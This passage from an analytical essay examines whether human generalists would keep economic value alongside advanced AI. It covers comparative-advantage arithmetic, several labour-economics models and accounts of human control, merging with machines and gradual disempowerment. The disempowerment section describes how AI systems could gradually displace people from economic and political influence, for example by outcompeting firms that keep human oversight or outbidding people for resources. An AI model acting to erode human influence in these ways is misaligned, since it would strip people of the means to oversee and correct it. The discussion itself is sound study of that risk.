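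AI agents also did most of the work on the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues. The agents searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the results, while people set the criteria and checked 30 papers at each stage. The researchers warn that these checks were small and that an early mistake could affect all the later steps. This is a modest example of integration, because the agents followed a plan that people had written.

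### Work without a fixed goal

A defender of the human-generalist view could object that nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed goal, such as winning a chess game or determining whether a patient has a disease. Nobody can estimate the probability that a flood plan is right until the city has decided how much risk to accept, whom to protect first and what it would give up to keep its view of the river. If people work out what they want while planning, the planner may contribute by changing the question, and an experiment with a fixed question would not measure that contribution.

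This objection has some force even against the study of general doctors. The doctors' plans were open-ended, but the specialists rated actions only for medical benefit and harm, ignoring money and the effects on the health system. A doctor who chose a cheaper test to leave money for other patients would have got no credit. The study shows that generalists struggled to improve on a machine across ten branches of medicine, but it did not test how well they weigh medicine against finance, which is mostly what the human-generalist view is about.

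But the objection doesn't show that people would be better at combining the fields, because the residents' right to choose their goals doesn't make the planner any more skilled at it. Once the residents have decided that they would rather pay more than lose the old harbour, a machine could look for a lawful, affordable plan that spares it. Much of that work has answers that someone can check. The planner might be better than a machine at finding out what the residents want, but that would need its own evidence. The lack of a fixed goal is also as much of a problem for her as for the machine, because it makes her mistakes hard to notice and learn from.

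### What would settle it

A blind comparison between a machine alone and generalist planners using a machine, like the flood-plan test suggested earlier, would be more informative if it also included a machine whose work another machine reviews, and specialists using the same machine as the planners. The problems should also have results within a year or two, so that the judges can assess the outcomes as well as the plans. Small drainage schemes might be suitable, because ordinary winter storms would test them.

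The researchers would also need a record of every change the planners made. Some changes would correct a fact or reconcile two fields, and others would alter the plan's goals. If the planners did better than the reviewing machine because they reconciled fields, that would be direct evidence for the human-generalist view. If their advantage came only from changing the goals, the city would need people to say what they wanted but might not need a person to put the plan together.

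The results of one experiment would apply only to the machines it used, so researchers should repeat it with each new generation. In chess, a 2005 tournament made people look like valuable partners for machines, but correspondence games two decades later give much less reason to think so. If people working with machines kept the same lead over machines alone as the machines improved, that would be far stronger evidence that people help than a large lead over one model.

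## Which kind of work would economics leave to people?

Even if a machine could put the flood plan together better than the planner, the city might still be better off giving her the job. The machine can't do other work while it is integrating, and if that other work is valuable enough, the planner should do the integration instead. She would then have a comparative advantage in integration. But comparative advantage can also leave people with the narrow work, and neither kind is guaranteed to pay well.

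### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose that in one hour an AI system can do either 100 specialist tasks, such as modelling the flood risk of a street, or 20 integrative tasks, such as reconciling that risk with the budget and the planning law. A human planner can do either one specialist task or two integrative tasks in an hour. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five specialist tasks for each integrative task it does, while she gives up only half of one, so she should do the integrative work. Her two integrative tasks free six minutes of the machine's time, in which it can do ten specialist tasks, whereas she would complete only one if she spent the hour on specialist work.

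Now suppose the machine improves until it can do 200 integrative tasks an hour, while the planner, who is out of practice, can do only one. In the time each takes to do an integrative task, the machine could do half a specialist task and she could do a whole one, so she should do specialist work.

| | Machine does 20 integrative tasks an hour, planner does 2 | Machine does 200 integrative tasks an hour, planner does 1 |
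|---|---|---|
| Machine's lead in specialist work | 100 times | 100 times |
| Machine's lead in integrative work | 10 times | 200 times |
| What the planner should do | Integrate | Specialist work |
| Most her hour is worth if an AI-hour costs $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |

The planner should do the work in which the machine's lead over her is smallest, which need not be integration.

The last row follows from the price of machine time. At $1 an hour, a machine that does 20 integrative tasks an hour does each for five cents, so nobody would pay the planner more than ten cents for two. Once it does 200 an hour, an integrative task costs half a cent and a specialist task costs one cent, so she could earn at most one cent an hour. If machine time cost $500 an hour instead, and the machine did 20 integrative tasks an hour as before, she could earn up to $50 an hour for integrating. Her pay therefore depends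 as much on the price of machine time as on her own skill.

According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, something that costs ten cents now would cost less than one cent in a year. But Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run only 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, though it could run billions on efficient open models. The world has more than three billion workers, so time on frontier models may stay scarce for some years even if time on weaker models does not.

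If the city had more machine time than it could use, saving six minutes of it would be worth nothing, so the planner's comparative advantage would earn her nothing. Handing work over also takes machine time, and a machine that needed more than six minutes to brief the planner and check her work would get more done without her.

### Workers and solvers

The example has only two kinds of task and one kind of person. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a richer model, in which people have equal time but different amounts of knowledge. Problems vary in difficulty, and a person who doesn't know enough to solve one can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes up some of the helper's time. Because much of the knowledge is tacit, nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve which problem. Less knowledgeable people therefore become "workers",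 who try each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help with the problems the workers can't solve.

Suppose 20 workers each take on one problem an hour and can solve 80% of them. A solver who can handle 95% of all problems spends 15 minutes on each request for help. The workers bring her the four problems an hour that they can't solve, which fills her time, and together they solve 19 an hour. If all 21 people worked alone, they would solve about 17 an hour.

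Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. They assume that the computing power to run these agents is plentiful compared with human time. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, while non-autonomous ones can only give advice.

If autonomous AI knows about as much as a human worker, the most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising machines, and some human workers move up to solve problems for the rest. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with machines for routine work and get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before. If autonomous AI knows as much as a human solver, people with little knowledge turn to it for help instead, and some human solvers go back to routine work. In that case, the least and most knowledgeable people both gain. Non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable people most because it advises them without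 competing for their work, but the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI.

This model ranks knowledge on a single scale, so a solver can do everything a worker can do and more. It has no particular place for someone who knows a little about four fields. It supports the human-generalist view only if the problems machines can't solve tend to cross several fields. People also act as solvers in the model only while some of them know more than the machine. Ide and Talamàs mention a textbook example in which machines match the most capable people and everyone's labour therefore earns the same.

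### Machines with a weak side

Ide and Talamàs's later model, in *The Turing Valley* (2026), gives knowledge two dimensions. Solving a problem takes enough knowledge in both, and machines have more than people in one dimension and less in the other. Machines try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to a person, who spends as long on each as she would on a new problem. Because machine time is plentiful and human time is scarce, people receive the gains from working together as wages.

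Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 problems. The planner and the machine can both solve 10 of them, only the planner can solve another 20, only the machine can solve 50, and neither can solve the remaining 20. Working alone, the planner would solve 30% of the problems she tried. If the machine goes first, it passes her the 40 it can't solve, and she can solve 20 of those, or 50%. The machine has removed 50 problems she couldn't solve and only 10 she could, so each hour of her time is worth more.

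Suppose the machine then improves in its weak dimension and solves 14 of the 40 problems it used to pass to her. If she could have solved four of those 14 and nobody could have solved the other ten, she now receives 26 problems and solves 16, or 62%. Her pay rises even though she receives fewer problems. If she could have solved ten of the 14, she would solve only ten of the remaining 26, or 38%, and her pay would fall.

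Pay can rise in this way only if people and machines are bad at combining what they know. Suppose they could pool their knowledge perfectly and so solve 15 of the 20 problems that neither could solve alone, including the ten that the machine later learns to solve by itself. The planner would finish 35 of the 40 problems she received (88%) before the machine improved, and 21 of 26 (81%) afterwards. Pooling knowledge well makes her time more valuable at first, but the machine's progress then reduces that value. Ide and Talamàs cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that current AI tools either succeed or fail, and rarely leave partial progress for someone else to build on.

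In the model, the gap between the results of people using AI and those of AI alone can also narrow while people's time becomes more valuable. In the example with poor integration, the machine and the planner together solve 80 problems at first, against 60 for the machine alone. After the improvement that raises her pay, they solve 90, against 74, so the gap narrows from 20 problems to 16. Ide and Talamàs apply the same reasoning to a 2025 experiment by Merali, in which more than 500 professionals worked with one of 13 AI models. Larger models did better alone while people's results with them stayed fairly flat, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the people's time was losing value.

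It matters that people stay ahead of the machine in one of the two dimensions, because if it overtook the planner in both, she couldn't solve any of the problems it passed on.

### Geniuses at the frontier

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models people who differ in how they answer questions, not in how much they know. Questions lie along a line one unit long, and only the question in the middle has a known answer. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, so they are less reliable on questions farther from it, and beyond some distance they do better not to answer. Geniuses work out each answer from scratch and always get it right, but the cost of doing so rises with the square of the distance. AI geniuses do the same at an equal or higher cost.

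At a distance d from the known answer, a routine worker adds a value of 1 − d/q, where q is the distance at which extrapolation becomes worthless. A human genius adds 1 − ηd² and an AI genius adds 1 − η′d², where η and η′ measure how hard original thought is for each. The table uses q = 0.3, η = 1 and η′ = 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Human lead over AI |
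|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before AI, the few human geniuses are most useful on questions at a distance of about 0.3 from existing knowledge, where routine workers can no longer help. Once AI geniuses are available in unlimited numbers, human geniuses should move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, because their lead over AI is greatest there. With the numbers used in this example, routine workers eventually lose all their work to AI. Agrawal and colleagues describe the remaining people as "ultra-specialised".

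In this model, people can contribute only if they are more efficient at original thought than machines. If η′ fell below η, machines would have the lead at every distance, and because the supply of AI geniuses is unlimited, people could add nothing.

The model also includes a manager, who sends each question to the right kind of worker but doesn't answer any. The manager has to know how far each question lies from existing knowledge and what each worker can do, so this role is the closest to a human generalist's. But the model assumes there is a manager, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a triage system could do the job.

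### If machines run out of problems

In the models so far, there are plenty of problems for everyone to work on. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on Agrawal and colleagues' paper, Garicano (2025) asks what happens if there is more compute than problems for it to solve.

As long as problems outnumber machines, compute has a price and people earn money by saving compute. If machines outnumber problems and can act without people, everyone who knows less than the machines loses their job. People who know more handle the exceptions, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the problems. If machines outnumber problems but each problem still needs a person for judgement, accountability or a physical act, everyone has work and all the income goes to labour. Wages become more equal, because deep knowledge adds little when a very capable machine is free.

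Garicano thinks radiology shows how much it matters whether a job still needs a person. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 some AI models were beating radiologists on benchmarks. Yet demand and pay for radiologists had reached record levels by 2025, because liability and the variety of real cases kept a person involved in each one.

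The supply of problems for machines can also grow, but someone has to prepare each one by specifying the job, providing the data and arranging to check the result. Suppose a finished task is worth $1, the machine succeeds 90% of the time, and preparing the task costs $0.30. The average return is $0.90, which leaves $0.60 after preparation. Firms will therefore keep preparing tasks until compute is scarce and its price reaches $0.60 a task, which keeps human time valuable too. If preparation cost $0.95, creating new tasks would lose money. Garicano concludes that people would be displaced like horses only if AI were autonomous, compute exceeded the available problems, and defining new problems cost too much.

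Preparing tasks resembles the planner's work of turning residents' complaints about wet cellars into questions a flood model can answer. The economic model therefore gives an important role to work that may require broad knowledge. But it gives no reason why people, rather than machines, would do this work, and a machine that did it more cheaply would help keep compute scarce.

### Which models favour generalists?

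In the model with workers and solvers, generalists do well if AI stays at the level of ordinary workers and its failures mostly involve several fields. Their prospects are much worse if AI reaches the level of human experts, because some solvers then return to routine work. In *The Turing Valley*, people keep a role in whichever part of the work the machine is weaker at. The planner therefore benefits if the machine is weaker at combining fields, and the inspector benefits if it is weaker at knowing how old brick culverts fail.

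*Genius on Demand* favours people who specialise in questions far from existing knowledge. They are not super-specialists in this report's sense, because they don't depend on machines for everything else, and a distant question might well involve several fields. Garicano's scenario in which every problem needs a person comes closest to producing the versatile citizens Dan Shipper hopes for, since free machine knowledge would make it easy to move between fields. But people would earn their pay mainly by being present, and the best integrators would earn only slightly more than anyone else.

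All of these results depend on the models' unexplained assumption about where the machine's lead is smallest. To find out where it is smallest, we have to look at how machines perform. For now, the studies in which researchers rejected AI agents' unaided work suggest that machines have a smaller lead in choosing and judging problems than in answering them, which helps the planner.

The inspector might still do better in the labour market than the planner, whose job is cognitive, because much of the inspector's work isn't. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* models what could happen by 2030. In its most extreme scenario, output is 32% higher but pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster, and workers move into them. The scenario isn't a forecast, and it compares cognitive work with other work rather than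 broad work with narrow.

### Would labour keep its value?

The history of automation gives workers one reason for optimism. Machines now do most of the tasks that people did in 1800, yet labour still receives roughly half of all income or a little more. Compared with her ancestors, an average worker also competes with many more people who are better than her at everything, yet she is much richer. But talented people can't copy themselves, and each needs food, sleep and years of education. AGI might be different because firms could add AI workers as fast as they could add computers.

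In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) tries to show what would happen if computers could do every kind of work and compute grew without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. His examples of bottlenecks include decision making and maintaining infrastructure, and a flood plan involves both. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and judging court cases.

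Restrepo finds that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. This is compatible with comparative advantage, which gave integration to the planner in the original example. Suppose each flood plan takes one integrative task and ten specialist tasks. A thousand planners can do 2,000 integrative tasks an hour, enough for 2,000 plans, and machines can do the matching specialist tasks in 200 machine-hours. Any further machine time produces no more plans unless the machines integrate too. The planners should still spend all their time integrating, as comparative advantage implies, while machines do some of the integration as well.

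Once machines do some of the integrating, an hour of a planner's time is worth only the compute it saves. Restrepo argues that wages would stay above zero, because compute always has another use, but would stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. By the estimates he cites, a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. Eight billion brains would perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as those computers, so people could still earn most of the income if AGI ran on so little compute. But if compute reached 10^54 operations a second, a long-run possibility he gives, labour's share would be less than one part in 10^26. These comparisons assume that replacing a person takes about as many operations as that person's brain performs, which may be far from true.

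Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone where nobody uses AGI, they would produce what they did before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding. If the economy was already using everyone efficiently, the move can't increase total output, so the workers must have been adding at least as much outside the zone as they produce inside it. Competitive wages match what workers add, so total wages can't have fallen.

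Individual workers could still lose a great deal. Restrepo shows that if the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than more compute, people whose skills machines can't yet match may earn large temporary premiums. Their wages then drop suddenly when machines can do the last of their tasks. Integration could be one of these skills, in which case the planner's pay might peak shortly before machines can do her job.

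Responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. They point out that his result compares full automation with none, while people today would be moving from partial automation to full. They cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages have fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. They also note that scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even with AGI. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such inputs matter, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy.

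Scarce resources are central to Barnett's (2025) argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a common formula for output, Y = AL^aK^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is technology. If AGI can replace people at every task, adding AI systems is like adding workers. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour and no new capital would cut wages by 84%. If capital also grew a hundredfold, wages would stay the same. But if output also depends on land, which can't grow, a and b might be 0.6 and 0.3. Wages would then fall by 37% even if labour and capital both grew a hundredfold.

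Barnett thinks better technology might make up for these losses for many years. He doesn't expect it to do so forever, because productivity can't keep growing indefinitely. Even 1% growth a year would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. When only people work, wages can't stay below what a person needs to survive, since the number of workers would shrink. With AGI, the lower limit becomes the cost of running a machine, which might be less than the cost of food. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These are personal guesses, and he stresses that people could still live well on other income if wages fell that far.

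Whether wages rise or fall depends on two assumptions, according to the economist Trammell in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. The first is whether doubling both people and machines would double output. The second is whether machines can replace people perfectly or adding machines still makes people slightly more productive. In the simplest version of his model, which holds fixed the technology that helps workers, full automation affects wages as follows.

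| If people and machines both double | Machines still make people a little more productive | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell thinks output would roughly double in an economy not too different from today's, because producers spend a fairly small share of income on natural resources. That counts against a rapid collapse in wages. But he also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. If machines working alone become productive enough, investors will put their capital into them and stop buying the tools that make people productive.

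Restrepo and Barnett therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce, while Barnett expects land and energy to become scarce too. In both accounts, the people who still work compete with machines that could replace them. Barnett adds that even with a comparative advantage, the planner could have plenty of useful work and still not earn enough to eat.

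Compute may also grow more slowly than either of them supposes. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% between 1994 and 2003 to 4% between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI's figures show the cost of AI performance falling much faster than that, although a firm also has to pay for installation, data and supervision.

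### When customers want a person

Some work may last because customers care who does it. In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas calls this the "relational sector", meaning goods and services whose value comes partly from a person's involvement. The number of people is limited, so their involvement would stay scarce even if machines made everything else abundant. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where a faster robot would not replace human athletes because spectators want to see people struggle and succeed.

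Demand for services that only a person can provide could protect wages better than comparative advantage does. Suppose people always spent 10% of their income on these services. Labour would then receive at least a tenth of all income, however fast the economy grew. If total income rose a hundredfold and the number of people providing these services stayed the same, their pay would rise a hundredfold too. Restrepo's result that labour's share of income falls to zero depends on the assumption that enough compute can make up for any lack of a human touch.

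He defends that premise with examples from health care. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system could match the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He also doubts that parents would refuse a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. These examples are persuasive where people mainly want a result, but less so where the person is part of what customers are paying for, as in a live concert.

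Most of this work rewards people for being human rather than for having general ability. A waiter, a footballer and a priest might keep their jobs without combining knowledge from different fields. Residents might also prefer to have a human planner explain why the new wall will spoil their view, and might trust her more because she has to live behind it. That would be a real job, but if the machine had written the plan and she only presented it, she would have the job because residents wanted a person, not because she could combine knowledge from different fields.

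### What the labour market shows so far

AI's clearest effects on employment so far have been on young people. Garicano cites a 2025 study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found that early-career employment was falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they estimated that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, although they saw no widespread displacement.

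Studies inside firms have often found that AI helps beginners. Garicano also cites research by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which found that an AI assistant for customer support helped less experienced and lower-skilled agents most. A firm can still need fewer beginners when an assistant makes each one more productive, especially if other AI systems do some of the work without them. Ide and Talamàs explain similar contrasts in the evidence by distinguishing AI that advises people from AI that does routine work itself.

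Some signs point to broader roles. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of mergers and acquisitions lawyers, in which automated document review had let junior lawyers spend more time on legal analysis and with clients. This fits Ng's observation that people are taking on more of the work within their own disciplines. But Ide and Talamàs also cite research on investment banks, where AI has taken over some of the tasks that brought junior analysts into contact with senior partners. Losing that contact may make it harder for analysts to learn the rest of the business.

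None of this evidence directly compares broad roles with narrow ones. The payroll study sorts workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI, and the customer-support study sorts them by experience and skill. Entry-level jobs are often narrow, so the fall in young people's employment might reflect an advantage for broad knowledge, but older workers usually have deeper knowledge too, which could equally explain it. Radiology doesn't settle the question either, because radiologists are highly specialised and have done well. To separate the effects of breadth and depth, researchers could compare pay and vacancies over several years in jobs that have similar seniority and exposure to AI but draw on different numbers of fields.

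We would learn little about superintelligence even from clear results. Today's labour market reflects machines that often need people, run on limited compute and do some things much worse than others. In the models, wages can respond differently once any of those conditions changes, and a skill may pay well only because machines can't do it yet. New technology also raised demand for horses for a long time, because railways created more local hauling. But as engines replaced horses on farms and roads, their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

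## How would people fare, on the competing accounts?

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own machines and make laws about them, so their wages alone would not decide how they lived. Accounts of life alongside very capable machines differ on what people would rely on, and only some require people to stay better than machines at combining knowledge from different fields.

### People keep control

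Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over AI, and controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as earlier technologies did. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan writes of the future of labour that "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

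Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI in offices to electricity in factories. Factory owners first tried to swap electricity in for steam and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around power that could be delivered anywhere in it, and he expects offices to adapt to AI about as slowly. In software, writing code was perhaps a third of the work, and that is the only part AI has shortened. People still have to decide what to build and understand the product well enough to take responsibility for it. He compares the change to boats getting engines, after which the crew stopped rowing and concentrated on where to go.

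On this account, the planner would spend less time drafting and more time specifying what the flood plan should achieve and testing the machine's work. This resembles the human-generalist view, but control could end up divided among people who each monitor one part of the system. Narayanan points out that a modern ship can have dozens of specialised roles at its controls, and that evaluating AI agents is already becoming a specialism. He also expects people to still need specialised knowledge, and advises them to master a task before they use AI for it so that they don't lose what little skill they have.

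People will keep control only if they get better results with AI than AI gets alone, or if laws and institutions leave them in charge anyway. Narayanan argues that people with AI can get better results. He thinks what people can do depends far more on their learning and tools than on their biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. A visitor from the ancient past would find today's people superintelligent for the same reason. In some tasks, such as predicting the weather a year ahead, no intelligence could do much better than people already do, because the world is unpredictable.

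He also thinks machines are less dependable than their scores suggest. His team tested models from three companies, released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an AI agent completes 70% of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70%, a city can give it those tasks and keep the rest, but if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, the city has to check everything.

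*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, but may have nowhere to move if machines take over brain work. Steering is brain work too. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that AI isn't necessarily like earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. Results from chess and medicine also count against Narayanan here, since people working with a strong machine have often done worse than the machine alone.

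His reply is partly political. He says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for dignity and democracy, even if the systems had good goals, and that people should use policy to prevent it. A city council, for example, can keep the final decision even when a machine plans better than any councillor. But this makes the account a goal to work towards rather than a forecast, and Narayanan accepts that in some distant future people might be unable to stay ahead. He and Kapoor warn, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, against changing one's whole outlook because of a single product. They were writing about readers disappointed by GPT-5, but the warning applies equally to readers impressed by GPT-6 Astra.

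### People are valued for their differences

Levy's account could hold even if machines became more intelligent than people. He starts from the Arctic and Australian explorers who died because they lacked what local people had learned over many generations. He calls this kind of learning cumulative culture. Each generation keeps the useful discoveries of the one before and adds small improvements, until the accumulated knowledge is more than any one person could invent, and perhaps more than one person could learn. He notes that human problem-solving has improved enormously in the last 50,000 years, while human intelligence has probably changed much less.

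Levy describes an experiment in which adults showed children and chimpanzees how to reach sweets with a rake, holding it tines down so that many sweets slipped through. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while the children tended to copy the inefficient method. The chimpanzees had acted more intelligently, but Levy thinks the human habit of copying benefits people in the long run. The explorers who did not roast the nardoo seeds show why, because they had no way to tell that roasting mattered.

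Culture can also make people's faults useful. Most people look for evidence that supports their own theory and neglect evidence against it. When scientists with rival theories do this, each finds the flaws in the other's theory, and the group gets nearer the truth than its members would alone. Levy suggests that designers who removed such biases from a machine might also remove something that helps groups reason well.

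If culture explains human success, machines that have only intelligence may be less formidable than people fear. But Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AIs acquiring culture too. They could draw on what people have written and might find better ways to accumulate knowledge, which would put them ahead of people in both intelligence and culture. His case for people then rests on diversity, because a group whose members think alike tends to become more extreme and to overlook possibilities. Levy argues that AIs might find it more efficient to use the real diversity of human culture than to simulate it, so they would have a reason to want people to flourish. People could also adopt some of the AIs' innovations and so fall less far behind.

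An invented example shows how much a weaker but different thinker could add. Suppose a machine's forecasts of flood height have an error variance of 1, and consulting more copies doesn't help because they all make the same mistakes. The planner's errors are typically three times as large, so their variance is 9, but they are independent of the machine's. The best weighted average gives her forecast a weight of one tenth and has an error variance of 0.9, 10% lower than the machine's alone. If her errors were ten times as large as the machine's, the reduction would be only about 1%. Levy likewise expects people to be more useful to AIs if they don't fall too far behind.

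Other machines could also fill the planner's role. A second machine, as accurate as the first but with independent errors, would cut the variance to 0.5, and adding the planner's forecast would then reduce it by only about another 5%. Wu and colleagues already got some useful diversity of this kind by combining medical models from different companies. Levy himself says that AIs might simulate diversity well enough to make real diversity unnecessary, and that his argument is far from decisive.

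Levy's partial answer is that some human culture may be in people's bodies and habits, so a machine couldn't learn it by reading. If so, people would still have something of their own to contribute, though the culvert inspector might have more of it than the planner.

Even if AIs needed human diversity, they might not need much of it. A few thousand people might supply most of the benefit, and AIs could value their opinions without giving them any power. People would also have to keep thinking differently from AIs, which could be difficult if they got most of their news, lessons and advice from AIs.

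### People merge with machines

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny devices will connect the brain's cortex to computers during the 2030s, and that people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

A merger would end the division of labour between human generalists and specialist machines. Instead of asking a machine about planning law, the planner would remember the relevant case as she now remembers the name of her street, and it might come to mind while she was thinking about the harbour. A link that brought useful knowledge to mind unprompted would have given the students who failed the tumour problem the help they needed. People would no longer have to choose between breadth and depth, because they wouldn't need to spend ten years learning each field.

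Such a link would have to carry ideas in a form the brain could use, which is much harder than carrying signals. It would also have to be safe and cheap enough for most people, or those who had it would become a new group that everyone else depended on. If a company ran the computers, the planner would in effect be renting part of her own mind from it.

Kurzweil's own numbers raise a deeper problem. If the enlarged mind is a million times as powerful as the brain, the brain supplies about a millionth of its power. The flood plan might be no worse without the brain, in which case the human part would be a figurehead rather than a contributor.

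Kurzweil's answer is that a person is a pattern of information rather than a particular piece of tissue. People remain themselves while their bodies replace the matter they are made of, so the planner could remain herself as more of her thinking moved into computers. If he is right, taking out her brain would remove only a small part of her, and the rest would keep working. But a machine that never had a brain attached wouldn't have to preserve anyone's personality or wait for slow neurons, so competition might favour minds with less and less of the human pattern in them.

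Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose a partnership between people and AI that does not alter the brain. They want developers to aim for AI that is good at doing AI research *with* people, from the first ideas to the experiments, and they expect this "symbiosis" to make both more capable and safer. But the human and the AI remain separate, so one can still ask whether the AI would do the work just as well alone.

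### People lose influence because nobody needs them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in AI. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems can't run without people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues say this need has encouraged rulers to build schools and extend political rights.

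If machines replaced people in all these roles, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers. Losses in one area could also spread to others. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement. Firms without careful human oversight would outcompete firms that kept it. People might stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would make their replacement more likely.

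People could get richer throughout this process. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. Suppose people direct $70 of every $100 spent and machines direct the other $30. If people's spending grew by 3% a year and machines' by 15%, both invented rates, people would be spending about 2.4 times as much after 30 years. But their share of spending would have fallen from 70% to about 8%, giving producers much less reason to care what they wanted.

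Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

All of this could happen without any decline in people's general ability. The people who owned the machines could ignore the planner even if she was still good at combining hydrology with law. She might even take part in the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If those teams won because they were efficient, while the machine's values gradually replaced their own in the work, the economy could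 drift away from what people want even though people were still involved in every part of it.

How people fared would depend largely on what they owned. Money doesn't reliably buy success now, because talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and some won't work for the highest bidder. A rich person who could run thousands of copies of an excellent AI engineer would not have this problem. People who own little would lose their main source of power, which is that others need their work. They could no longer threaten to withhold it or use it to build a company that beat a richer rival. Capital, meaning machines, data centres and the money to buy them, would matter more than it does now, and whoever held it when machines replaced labour might keep their advantage indefinitely. A basic income paid by the state could make everyone comfortable without reducing that advantage.

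*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) looks for evidence in rentier states, whose governments live mostly on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and services for citizens while giving them little say in politics. Norway also has large oil revenues, and it has a generous welfare state and a healthy democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and all these countries still need some people to work. The comparison suggests that governments can have reasons to look after people besides needing their work, and that people can live comfortably without having political influence.

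Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out resistance. In them, he argues, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI to set off political movements, counter-movements and perhaps major conflicts, which could slow the process, reverse it or send countries in different directions. He points out that people act on what they believe is coming, just as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank.

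This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, though conflict could also leave people worse off. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but doubt that this would be enough, because the economy, the state and the culture would all be pushing the same way. A general strike can stop a country that still runs on human labour, but people who wait until their labour is no longer needed will have lost one of their best means of resisting.

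People can hand work to machines without losing influence. A city that hires an engineer gives up many decisions but can still change her instructions or dismiss her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. For the city on the tidal river, the questions are whether residents could still take the flood plan away from the machine and whether anyone would then know what to do with it.

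### People are provided for

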